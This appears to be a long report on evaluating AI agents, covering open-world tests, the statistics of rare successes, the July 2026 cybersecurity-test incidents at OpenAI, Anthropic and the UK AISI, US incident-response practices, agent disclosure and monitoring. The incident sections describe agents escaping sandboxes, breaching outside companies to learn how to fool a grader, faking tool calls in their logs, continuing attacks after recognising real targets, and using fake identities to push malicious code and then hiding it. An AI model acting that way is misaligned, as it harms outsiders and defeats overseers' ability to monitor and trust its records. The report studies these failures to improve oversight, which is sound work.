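Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, a compiler expert, reviewed the compiler's code and was generally impressed. Others complained that it could not compile "hello world", traditionally a programmer's first program, without extra set-up. Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed because the project never specified what it was measuring. The compiler was impressive as evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but much less impressive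 as a product for programmers to use.

### What one success proves

A single success shows that an agent can do a task, but very little about how often it will. Suppose the agent that published the app has a probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt. If *p* were below 5%, a single attempt would succeed less than one time in 20, so the usual 95% standard rules out only those values. The true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. After *n* successes in *n* independent attempts, the lower limit is

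*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is 74% for ten successes. Ten runs of the App Store test would cost about $10,000 at the original price, and ten compilers would cost $200,000.

Even the 5% limit holds only if the team would have reported a failure. If 20 teams each try a task that agents complete 5% of the time, the chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If only successful teams publish, readers will see an impressive demonstration but not the failed attempts. This kind of selection is a real concern because many groups began running open-world evaluations at roughly the same time, according to Arvind Narayanan, a member of the CRUX team quoted by Princeton University. CRUX deserves some credit for publishing the scores of its two rejected papers as prominently as its published app.

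Kapoor and colleagues accept that an agent's best result is weak evidence of its reliability. They recommend that evaluators with enough resources also report the success rate for a given budget, or pass@k over many attempts. A low success rate may be enough to justify an early warning like the one to Apple, because a spammer can keep submitting.

Counting failures is no more informative. Both papers were rejected, but with only two papers, that result is consistent at the 95% level with an agent that succeeds on as many as 78% of such questions. A rate that high is hard to believe because the trajectories show the agents making the same mistakes on both questions and ignoring the same kind of advice. Reading trajectories closely can partly make up for a small sample, though it can't provide a failure rate.

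Success at one long task may also be weak evidence of success at another. Opus 4.6 got an app through Apple's review almost unaided, yet the newer Opus 4.8, in the same scaffold and with a larger budget, couldn't produce an acceptable research paper. Open-world tests are good at revealing unexpected behaviour within a task, but each one covers very little of the range of possible tasks, which limits what evaluators can learn from it about how an agent will handle unfamiliar uses.

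### What evaluators should report

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for designing and reporting these tests. Almost every earlier project they surveyed failed to do at least one of four basic things: state clearly what it measured, record human help, publish the agents' trajectories, and report cost and capability together.

| Recommendation | A problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| State what the test measures and what a success would imply | Supporters and critics of the compiler were judging different things |
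| Record when, why and how people intervened | Readers can't otherwise tell the agent's work from the help it received |
| Analyse the trajectories and publish them | The final result gave no sign of the invented phone number |
| Monitor the agent while it works | In another project, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails |
| Carry out dry runs first | Faults in the scaffold can spoil an expensive main run |
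| Report the cost | Readers can judge whether a larger budget might have produced more |

Most of these take little effort compared with the test itself. Monitoring would probably protect outsiders the most, because a team that reads the trajectory afterwards can't recall an email that has already been sent. If a team keeps adjusting the scaffold until a dry run succeeds, the main run is no longer a first attempt, and readers should know how many attempts came before it. In the research study, the team practised on the same two questions it later used, but limited its changes to ones that would help with machine-learning research in general.

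### Objections to the method

Open-world tests can't rank models, because two runs of the same model may differ more than runs of two different models, and nobody can afford enough runs to average this out. For example, Sol spent its budget much faster than Opus 4.8 did, but one run is too few to tell whether it usually would. These tests are therefore little help to a buyer comparing two agents. Kapoor and colleagues concede this limitation and leave ranking to benchmarks.

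Another objection is that human help makes it hard to say what the agent achieved by itself. Kapoor and colleagues reply that help gets the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and that careful records let readers judge for themselves. This works well enough for a best-case test. However, testers must use their judgement to decide which obstacles are incidental, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge about the OpenClaw crash. A shop would have to restart its crashed agent whoever was at fault, so a shop using the App Store test to assess an agent should count all five interventions.

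However, failing despite help can be stronger evidence that an agent can't do a task. Besides fixing the OpenClaw bug, Kirgis and colleagues gave the research agents an extra day and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly. The authors still rejected both papers, so the agents would presumably have done no better without the help.

Progress over several years will also be difficult to measure with open-world tests, because the difficulty of tasks on live websites can change. Apple may change its forms or its standards, and the web accumulates solutions that a later agent can find. An agent that publishes an app next year may be more capable, or it may have had an easier task. Kapoor and colleagues accept this drawback of testing in real conditions. They recommend publishing trajectories for other good reasons, but doing so makes the problem worse by giving later agents a record of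 how an earlier one succeeded. Unpublished papers avoid the problem, but each works only until its authors release it, as has already happened with the paper on traits.

The people who run these tests also tend to report on them. Anthropic ran the shop and the compiler project, and it sells the model used in both. Outsiders have checked parts of that work. Lattner read the compiler's code, and Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* journalists try to exploit the shop's agent. The journalists persuaded the agent to give away its stock, according to Kapoor and colleagues.

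CRUX also has conflicts of interest. The researchers who graded the agents' papers are coauthors of the study, and some of CRUX's core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this, along with the team's predictions and its disagreements about what went wrong. They have published the graders' full reviews but withheld the detailed trajectory for the paper that is still unpublished, so outsiders can't yet check that half of the analysis.

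Disclosure lets readers look for bias in how a team interprets a run, but the team still chooses which task to run. A company could choose tasks that suit its model, and a sceptical group could choose tasks that agents are likely to fail. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that people with different expectations run these tests, and they invite critics to collaborate on the next ones. It would also help if the critics chose some of the tasks and everyone agreed beforehand to publish the results.

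## When tests affected real systems

The App Store test put its agent in contact with Apple on purpose. In July 2026, two AI companies and a government institute learned that agents in their cybersecurity tests had reached outsiders the testers had not meant to involve. Each organisation was testing how well models can attack computer systems and had assumed that the attacks would stay inside the test.

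### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that it believed were cut off from the internet and from one another. The agents could install software from an internal repository that the sandboxes shared.

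Some agents used the repository to exchange messages. They later got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw and broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face, which discovered the intrusion itself. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and told law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

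According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already used the repository to communicate in May and compromised it in early July, which caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account based on six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both research organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files to a shared board, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. More than 90% of the agents already active on the board when the attack began soon joined in, although their reasoning showed they recognised it was outside their task.

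In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the specified weakness could not be exploited. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags without completing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and inferred that a grader would read their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They attacked a real company to learn how to fool this check, but OpenAI had not set it up, and the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. An evaluator who predicts an agent's behaviour from the grading rules alone would have missed this, because the agents acted on a mistaken idea of those rules.

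The agents also faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 trajectories, so that the record showed one command while a different one actually ran. The fakes the investigators found were small trials, but the investigators could not rule out having missed better ones. Evaluators usually look for reward hacking by reading trajectories, which works only if the agent cannot change them.

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and agreed on its questions, which did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. The count of messages is therefore more reliable than the account of motives, which depends on how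 the agents and investigators interpreted very long records.

According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The company says it has taken measures to prevent agents from organising complex attacks on their own.

### Anthropic's search through old runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

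The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a machine on a fictional network. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided it. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

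| Model | What it reached | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, including several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 (one run) | 15 systems that ran a malicious package it had published, one of them a security company's scanner | Considered the possibility, then decided it was still in a simulation |
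| Internal research model (one run) | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Decided that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then treated the systems' 2026 date as evidence that the setting was staged. The model behaved worse because it had mistaken the real world for a test.

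Anthropic sees these incidents more as a failure of the harness and of its own operations than of alignment. That is fair for the early part of each run, since the agents had false information and an instruction to attack. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going in all four runs after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic also notes that only the newest model stopped, but cautions that three uncontrolled incidents can't show that newer models behave better.

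The earliest incident dates from April, so up to three months passed before anyone noticed. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions either. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began. It plans to monitor its test records continuously and to check test suppliers more rigorously.

### The UK institute's open connection

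The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave AI agents an internet connection so that they could download tools, but misjudged how they would use it. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. A sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it.

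In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

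The behaviour began on 25 July and continued until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. Such a system might have caught the behaviour days earlier, and AISI is now building one. It is also adding finer controls on internet access and extra checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

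### Why the counts are not failure rates

Agents acted outside the rules in 8.2% of AISI's runs, while about one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a breach. The first rate is almost 2,000 times the second, but the difference is very weak evidence of how safe the agents were, because every agent in AISI's test had a working internet connection and Anthropic does not report how many of its 141,006 runs had one. The share of Anthropic's agents that attacked outsiders when they had a connection could be far higher than one in 23,500.

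| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, until agents found a way through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Usual safeguards | Reduced | Off | Cyber filters off |
| Task | Attack a program | Attack a fictional network | Attack a simulated network |
| Who found the problem | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a later review | AISI's security team |

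Few products run under these conditions. The shop's refund agent isn't instructed to break into anything, and its model has whatever protections the developer applies to public versions. Anthropic believes its standard safeguards would have blocked what its models did, but it has not reported checking this directly by running the same tests with those safeguards on.

The rate also differed between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. That is nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), compared with one of Sol's 35 (3%). The five remaining models had none in 44 runs, but by the 3/*n* rule that is still consistent with a rate of up to about 7%.

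Even these figures are based on treating the runs as independent, which they were not. One agent in AISI's test posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. On OpenAI's message board, one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others. If agents can communicate, 700 participants in an attack are not 700 separate failures, and a single failure can do much more damage than an average rate suggests.

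The three cases also don't show how common such incidents are. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, cites Greenblatt's point that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders, while incidents inside their own systems can stay hidden. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

### What the testers failed to predict

In these incidents, evaluators failed to predict what would happen in settings they had built themselves. They had chosen the tools, instructions and network, and could record every step. A company whose customers add their own tools has none of these advantages.

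The three cases support this point to different degrees. Anthropic's main mistake was not knowing that its network connection was open. If it had known, it could have guessed that an agent looking for a way into a company might attack a real one of the same name. OpenAI had signs of the problem two months in advance, so its failure was partly inattention. AISI's case is the best evidence that agents themselves were hard to predict, because its network worked as planned and the deception still surprised its staff. None of the incidents involved a customer adding a tool or a new kind of work, so they don't show how much harder prediction becomes as uses spread.

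Agents in all three tests faced tasks that they could not complete, or thought they could not. Many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks. Two of Anthropic's incidents began when Claude had trouble reaching its intended target. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. Faulty tasks distort benchmark scores, and apparently they can also lead an agent to break the rules. But faulty tasks are only part of the explanation, since AISI reports that some agents did the same when they had everything they needed.

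AISI's plan to check that every task is solvable should make its tests safer, but it would also exclude impossible tasks, which deployed agents will meet all the time. A customer may demand a refund that the returns policy forbids, or the payment system may be down. The shop's evaluator should include a few requests like these in an isolated copy of the shop and observe what the agent tries when it can't fulfill them by permitted means.

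### Realism and containment

Evaluators give agents internet access because real attackers have it. Testing a model without it, or with a poor scaffold, may underestimate what the model can do. But each connection that makes a test more realistic also gives the agent another way to affect people outside the test.

If the websites, companies and maintainers are all simulated, an agent can attack them without hurting anyone, and evaluators can repeat the run enough times to estimate how often it does so. They could not responsibly repeat AISI's most serious run even once with live access. But the simulation has to respond convincingly, and the agent may notice that it is in one. Evaluators also have to be sure that the simulation is cut off from real systems. Anthropic thought it was running simulations, and their realism contributed to one of the breaches because the fictional target shared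 its name with a real company.

An evaluator can instead allow the agent to contact only a short list of approved addresses. This would have met AISI's stated need to let agents download tools, and the institute already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations. But agents can still get out through an approved address. The repository in OpenAI's test was meant to let agents install software, but they used it as a message board and then as a route to the internet.

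Clearer instructions take less effort than either. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were part of the exercise, and AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone. Such an instruction makes sense in a capability evaluation, but it changes what a safety evaluation measures. An agent that leaves strangers alone because the prompt tells it to may not do so when a user forgets to mention it.

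Evaluators can run some tests with real people who agree to take part, as the student did in METR's 2023 phishing test. This lets evaluators see a realistic attempt at deception without exposing anyone to it without their consent. But each run takes staff time, so the approach would suit a few close studies better than a benchmark with hundreds of tasks.

### The US practices of October 2026

On 16 October, the US national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published voluntary advice for organisations that run such tests, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The title uses "super intelligence" (SI) because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use that term for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

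The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator has stated or implied. The incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation, so OpenAI's agents had probably caused one by early July, when they compromised the repository but nobody outside the company had yet been harmed. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have led to an incident but didn't.

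"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If hidden instructions on a web page make the refund agent send money to a stranger, that is a serious failure but not a control incident. Anthropic's cases are harder to classify because the agents had an instruction to attack and no stated limit on where to look for the flag. However, the agencies' examples include exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error.

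The ten practices fall into five stages, and most of them correspond to something that went wrong in the summer.

| Stage | Practices | A related problem in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; trained staff | OpenAI's agents shared a repository that let them communicate |
| Detect | Monitoring; protection of the monitors | AISI did not watch its test as it ran, and OpenAI's agents faked parts of their records |
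| Respond | Keeping evidence; shutting down unwanted activity | AISI's agents were active for about three days before staff stopped them |
| Recover | Checking containment before restarting | A model first gained administrator access to OpenAI's repository on 26 June, and the ExploitGym runs began on 7 July |
| Report | Telling those affected, the government and the public | Two breached organisations did not know until Anthropic told them |

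NIST, NSA and CISA recommend preparing by giving agents access only to what a task requires, stating the task's limits in the instructions and using single-use infrastructure where possible. They also tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. This warning is the most useful of the recommendations because all three testers had relied on a boundary to contain the agents or on agents not abusing what they could reach. However, evaluators can't use it to predict which misconfiguration an agent will find.

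Operators should also plant decoys that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds, and restart agents only after checking that the monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. When the practices were issued, Anthropic had already stopped all its cyber evaluations, and AISI had halted the related ones and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Neither organisation's account of its incident gives a date or conditions for restarting.

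Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the most detailed federal guidance on securing test sandboxes. The guidance is advisory and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents, but it is not intended for a shop that uses one agent to handle refunds. The agencies also leave a common scale for incident severity to future work, so for now each company can decide how serious an incident was.

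Reporting may become less voluntary than the document suggests. On 10 October, a new White House body told AI companies to report out-of-control agents to federal authorities immediately or face consequences, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*.

On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a meeting that NIST held in May with more than 400 participants. NIST plans to update its general guide to handling cybersecurity incidents and may add a section on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond. AISI's case supports this warning, since a quick response to the alert could not undo three days of activity.

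In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do recommend coordinating with affected parties and setting up a channel for reports from outsiders. But both measures depend on someone noticing the intrusion, and in Anthropic's cases neither the tester nor the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed it.

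### Whether to keep running such tests

AISI argues that the incident is a reason to continue testing, because its purpose is to find this kind of behaviour before more capable models are widely deployed. If it had never tested Mythos 5 on a hard task with an open internet connection, users might have been the first to learn that the model would invent identities to deceive a programmer. Without such tests, developers would also release models with less evidence about what the models can do. Customers would still run the agents on the open internet, and they keep fewer records than evaluators do.

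But the people who bore the risk had not agreed to it. A maintainer had to deal with fake colleagues, and a security company lost its credentials to a test it did not know about. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. If the agent had been more persuasive or the reviewer more tired, malicious code could have entered software that the public uses.

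These arguments conflict less than they seem to. AISI could have learned most of what it wanted from its test with a download-only connection, and Anthropic never wanted a connection, so tighter limits would do little harm to either evaluation. They would interfere more with open-world tests such as the App Store run, which require contact with a real company and so must rely more on live monitoring. Evaluators should have to explain why a particular test needs live access, a rule AISI has now adopted for itself.

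## Who tests each application, and proposals for testing after release

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI published accounts of their failed tests, but most companies that sell agents publish far less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public information about 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23.

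### How the index was made

The team used AI research tools to find 95 candidate agents, then applied three sets of criteria. An agent had to act with some independence, which meant making at least three tool calls by itself and being able to change things on a computer. It also had to matter, for example by having at least 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Finally, it had to be a public product that people could use for general tasks without programming. The 30 agents that qualified were 12 chat products, such as ChatGPT Agent, five browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet, and 13 platforms on which businesses set up their own agents, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio.

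Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all. Each researcher took a group of fields and completed it for every agent to keep the standard consistent, and a second researcher reviewed every entry. The researchers relied on public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test the agents. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

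The index uses "None found" where the researchers found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that something did not exist. Missing safety results therefore don't prove that a company ran no tests. It may have tested privately or may show results only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The researchers also recorded facts about each agent but not about its underlying model, so a company that had tested only the model could still have a blank entry. They are less likely to have overlooked many published results, since the companies had a month to point them out. An unpublished test is still of little use to a buyer, because the refund agent's owner can't judge whether it covered anything like refunds without seeing it.

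The gaps were largest for business platforms, where customers have the most freedom to add tools and jobs. Across eight safety fields, the team found no information for 66% of the entries on these platforms, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields. Only three agents had documented outside testing, namely Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

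Only four products had a system card (a developer's report on its tests) that covered the agent as well as the model. Nine had published capability scores, often without safety results. The index dates from December 2025 and is skewed towards well-known products. Disclosure may have improved since then, and it may be better or worse among smaller companies.

### Who controls the agent and who can see it

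If the shop had set up its refund agent on one of these business platforms, three organisations would share responsibility for it, and each would see a different part of what it does.

| Organisation | What it controls | What it can observe | What it can't easily observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | The model and its training | Requests and replies that pass through its service | Whether a refund was correct |
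| Product's builder | The scaffold, the tools on offer and the default permissions | How customers set up their agents, and sometimes their runs | The model's training, or the shop's unwritten rules |
| The shop | Instructions, active tools, permissions and the mix of work | Orders, payments and complaints | How the model works, or what others tested |

The division varies between products. Staufer and colleagues contrast ChatGPT Agent with Breeze, an agent platform from the business software company HubSpot. OpenAI makes both the model and the scaffold for ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. HubSpot runs the scaffold for Breeze but uses OpenAI's models and leaves much of the set-up to its customers. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and its customers cannot inspect the model. No company in the index has much control over outside tools.

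Breeze also shows how a test can miss the setups customers use. By default, an agent's actions require approval, but customers can set up agents that start automatically and work in the background without approval. If HubSpot tested only the default, it would learn little about those agents. HubSpot reports that a security firm tried to break into Breeze, but has not published the methods or results.

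This division may matter less for dangerous knowledge, which comes from the model. Nearly all the indexed agents use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so evaluators could test for such knowledge across most of the market by studying a few models thoroughly. This would work less well for behaviour that changes with tools and permissions, as refusals do. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure regulators and buyers.

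It makes sense for each organisation to test the part it controls. But when a shop uses an agent, only the shop knows when an employee has started giving the agent supplier invoices, and the shop is usually the least able to write a test for that use. A proposal for better testing should therefore include a way to find new uses and address them before they cause harm, and it should assign the cost to someone who can afford it.

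### Tests generated for each agent

If software could write the tests, the shop's lack of evaluation staff would matter less. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, describe EvalAgent, a system from Amazon's cloud division that produces a test for a particular agent. It consists of the coding agent Claude Code with added instructions on evaluation, reusable code and access to current software documentation. It works in six stages:

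1. **Plan.** EvalAgent reads the agent's code and records of earlier runs, then chooses what to measure, usually one to three things. For the refund agent, it might choose whether each refund followed the policy.
2. **Write test cases.** Each case contains a request and a description of how the agent should respond.
3. **Add recording.** EvalAgent inserts a few lines into the agent's code so that each run leaves a record.
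4. **Collect the records.** The agent attempts the test cases, and software reduces each record to the relevant inputs, outputs, tool calls and times.
5. **Write and run the grader.** Ordinary code checks facts such as the sum paid, while a language model judges matters such as whether an email was clear.
6. **Report.** EvalAgent lists the failures, their likely causes and possible fixes.

The team tried it on 20 agents from 14 fields, including hotel search, medical documents and noughts and crosses. They asked for two evaluations of each agent, one with a general instruction and one with specific requirements. An evaluation counted as usable if its code ran on the first attempt and gave meaningful results. An evaluation whose grader gave every run a zero, for instance, did not count. The table shows the results when every method used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

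| Method | Usable evaluations, out of 40 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A single prompt | 7 | 17.5% |
| Claude Code with the agent's code only | 24 | 60% |
| Claude Code with the code and run records | 14 | 35% |
| Claude Code with both, plus a planning stage | 12 | 30% |
| EvalAgent | 26 | 65% |

The paper's abstract highlights the rise from 17.5% to 65%, but the best alternative produced only two fewer usable evaluations than EvalAgent. That alternative's score is probably too high, because Zhou and colleagues say some of its evaluations ran on stand-in data instead of the agent's real behaviour, and their scoring rule should have excluded those.

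EvalAgent's tests also seem better designed. One rival graded travel plans by searching for 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit. Three experts compared EvalAgent's work with that of the version that planned first, and preferred EvalAgent's in 79.5% of their judgements. Nine of EvalAgent's 14 failures came from the same small coding error, and the team estimates that fixing it would raise the success rate to 87.5%.

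The study doesn't measure whether the tests find harm. Every method worked from records the team had collected beforehand, and the judges considered qualities such as whether the measures were relevant and the code well organised. A more direct check would be to plant a known fault, such as a refund agent that emails a customer's address to a stranger, and see whether the generated test detects it. A plan with three measures could easily cover refunds, tone and speed but not the disclosure of addresses.

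EvalAgent reveals a new use only if someone runs it again with records of that use. It would find a new tool in the agent's code, but the code doesn't change when employees start pasting in invoices. The shop could run EvalAgent before letting the agent handle invoices, so testing could happen before any harm. Writing a test took only about four minutes and two million tokens, not counting the agent's own runs, but about a third of the tests needed debugging. EvalAgent also needs the agent's source code, and 23 of the 30 products in the index were fully closed, so the builder would often have to run the test for its customers.

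### Limits and duties for each deployment

An organisation can also reduce its dependence on tests by controlling what each agent may do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) draws on a meeting of researchers, companies and governments in Singapore in May 2026. It was published with a companion report on managing agents' risks, which accepts that tests before release are a poor guide to what an agent will do in operation. The companion report sets out ten principles, arranged by the stage of an agent's life at which they matter most. Most become concrete only when someone applies them to a particular job.

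| Principle | What it requires | How the shop might apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only the access that the current task needs | The agent can open only the orders of the customer who is writing |
| Validated deployment | Tests of the particular agent, then a gradual release | The agent handles refunds under £20 before it handles larger ones |
| Runtime assurance | Comparison with normal behaviour, and containment if it changes | Software pauses the agent if it starts emailing unfamiliar addresses |
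| Interruptibility | A stop control that the agent cannot alter | The payment system has its own off switch |
| Human oversight | Approval of serious, irreversible or unusual actions | An employee approves any refund above £100 |

The first rule in the table would have stopped the refund agent from giving a stranger a customer's address, even though nobody had tested for that leak. The shop could enforce the rule without predicting the stranger's question, provided it had a reliable way to tell who was writing.

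Casper and Mindermann also divide the work between organisations. To apply least privilege, the agent's developer should limit permissions to what the current task needs, the deploying organisation should decide which actions need fresh approval, and the cloud platform should provide isolated environments for the agent. The model's developer should tell the others about material changes, such as further training, so that they can renew the credentials used to verify the agent. This would help because tests commonly go out of date when the model changes, and the shop may not know that it has.

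Companies already apply some of this advice. Claude Code can restrict the files an agent may change and the network it may reach, because an agent free of one restriction could get around the other. Codex has no network access by default. But an organisation that deploys an agent can undo such protections. The Chinese company Huawei warns that OpenClaw runs with its user's permissions unless someone isolates it, so an attacker who takes over the agent controls the whole machine. Huawei also advises against granting permissions in one click to save time, which suggests that people do this.

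Singapore's government has issued separate guidance that comes closer to managing risk by application. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI governance framework for agentic AI* (2026), organisations should begin by choosing suitable uses for agents and limiting the agents' powers. MLex (2026) reports that a revision in May, informed by more than 60 companies, added guidance on monitoring and on change controls, which require someone to review a change before it takes effect. At the shop, a change control could mean that nobody gives the agent a new tool or kind of work until someone has tested it.

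Limits apply before harm occurs, but they reveal new uses only indirectly. If the agent repeatedly asks for a file that its permissions don't cover, someone may be giving it unfamiliar work. The shop bears part of the burden through slower work and extra staff time. If the agent asks for approval 200 times a day, an employee may stop reading the requests. The companion report warns about this overload, but describes its findings as exploratory. It documents which practices companies and governments have adopted or recommended, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of how much harm those practices prevent.

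### Records of agents in use

The shop cannot rely on generated tests or limits to find out what its agent has started doing. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) propose three kinds of record for this purpose in *Visibility into AI Agents*.

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's output that shows an agent produced it, and possibly which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in a request to a website. Designers must choose which outputs carry the label, who can read it and how precisely it identifies the agent. The label can also point to an "agent card" that lists the model, its test results, the agent's tools and the people responsible. If the refund agent kept sending faulty requests to a courier, the courier could use the label to refuse them and tell the company responsible.

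Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen and can block them or alert someone. It suits clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on sending out passwords. It can also combine information from many agents. One agent moving money between accounts may be harmless, but thousands doing so at once could overload a bank. A monitor can miss harm that shows up only later, as when an agent screens job applicants unfairly for a year.

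Activity logs record some of an agent's inputs and outputs for later study. An investigator could use a log to connect the stranger's question, the order lookup and the email that disclosed the address. Chan and colleagues suggest that both the company running the agent and the companies providing its tools could keep logs. Having both is a useful check, because OpenAI's agents faked some of the tool calls in their own records. Casper and Mindermann recommend logs that show whether anyone has altered them, but such a log can still contain an entry that was false from the start. The payment company's records would show, for example, whether a refund really went through.

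Staufer and colleagues report that companies had adopted these measures unevenly by the end of 2025. Seven of the 30 agents had stable published details that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which let websites verify where they came from. Ten agents gave users detailed records of their actions, but 12 offered no usage monitoring beyond a warning about usage limits.

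More of the infrastructure is now available. Casper and Mindermann report that Google and Alibaba offer identities for individual agents on their cloud services, and that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can verify signed requests. An extension to MCP lets a company control which tools an agent may use on an employee's behalf. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. These examples don't show how many organisations use these features or read the resulting records.

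Reading the logs takes a lot of work. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to document their own work automatically, which is harder to arrange with people, but that agents act too fast and too often for traditional monitoring. The shop can check a sample instead. Suppose invoices make up 10% of its agent's work and the agent fails on 10% of them. If an employee checks 300 random log entries, the chance of finding at least one failed invoice is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If invoices make up only 1% of the work, the chance falls to about 26%. The employee would do better to sort the log by kind of work and check 30 invoices, which gives a 96% chance of finding a failure.

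Logs are the most direct way to discover a new use, and they give the shop the real tasks it needs to estimate its agent's failure rate. Stein's census of tools and Anthropic's usage data show broader trends, but neither would cover the shop's own invoices. However, a log alone can only record harm, not prevent it. Monitoring can stop a payment, and an identifier can let another company refuse a request, if someone has anticipated the problem well enough to write the rule. The company running the agent pays to store and check the records, and its customers give up some privacy.

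### The objections to monitoring

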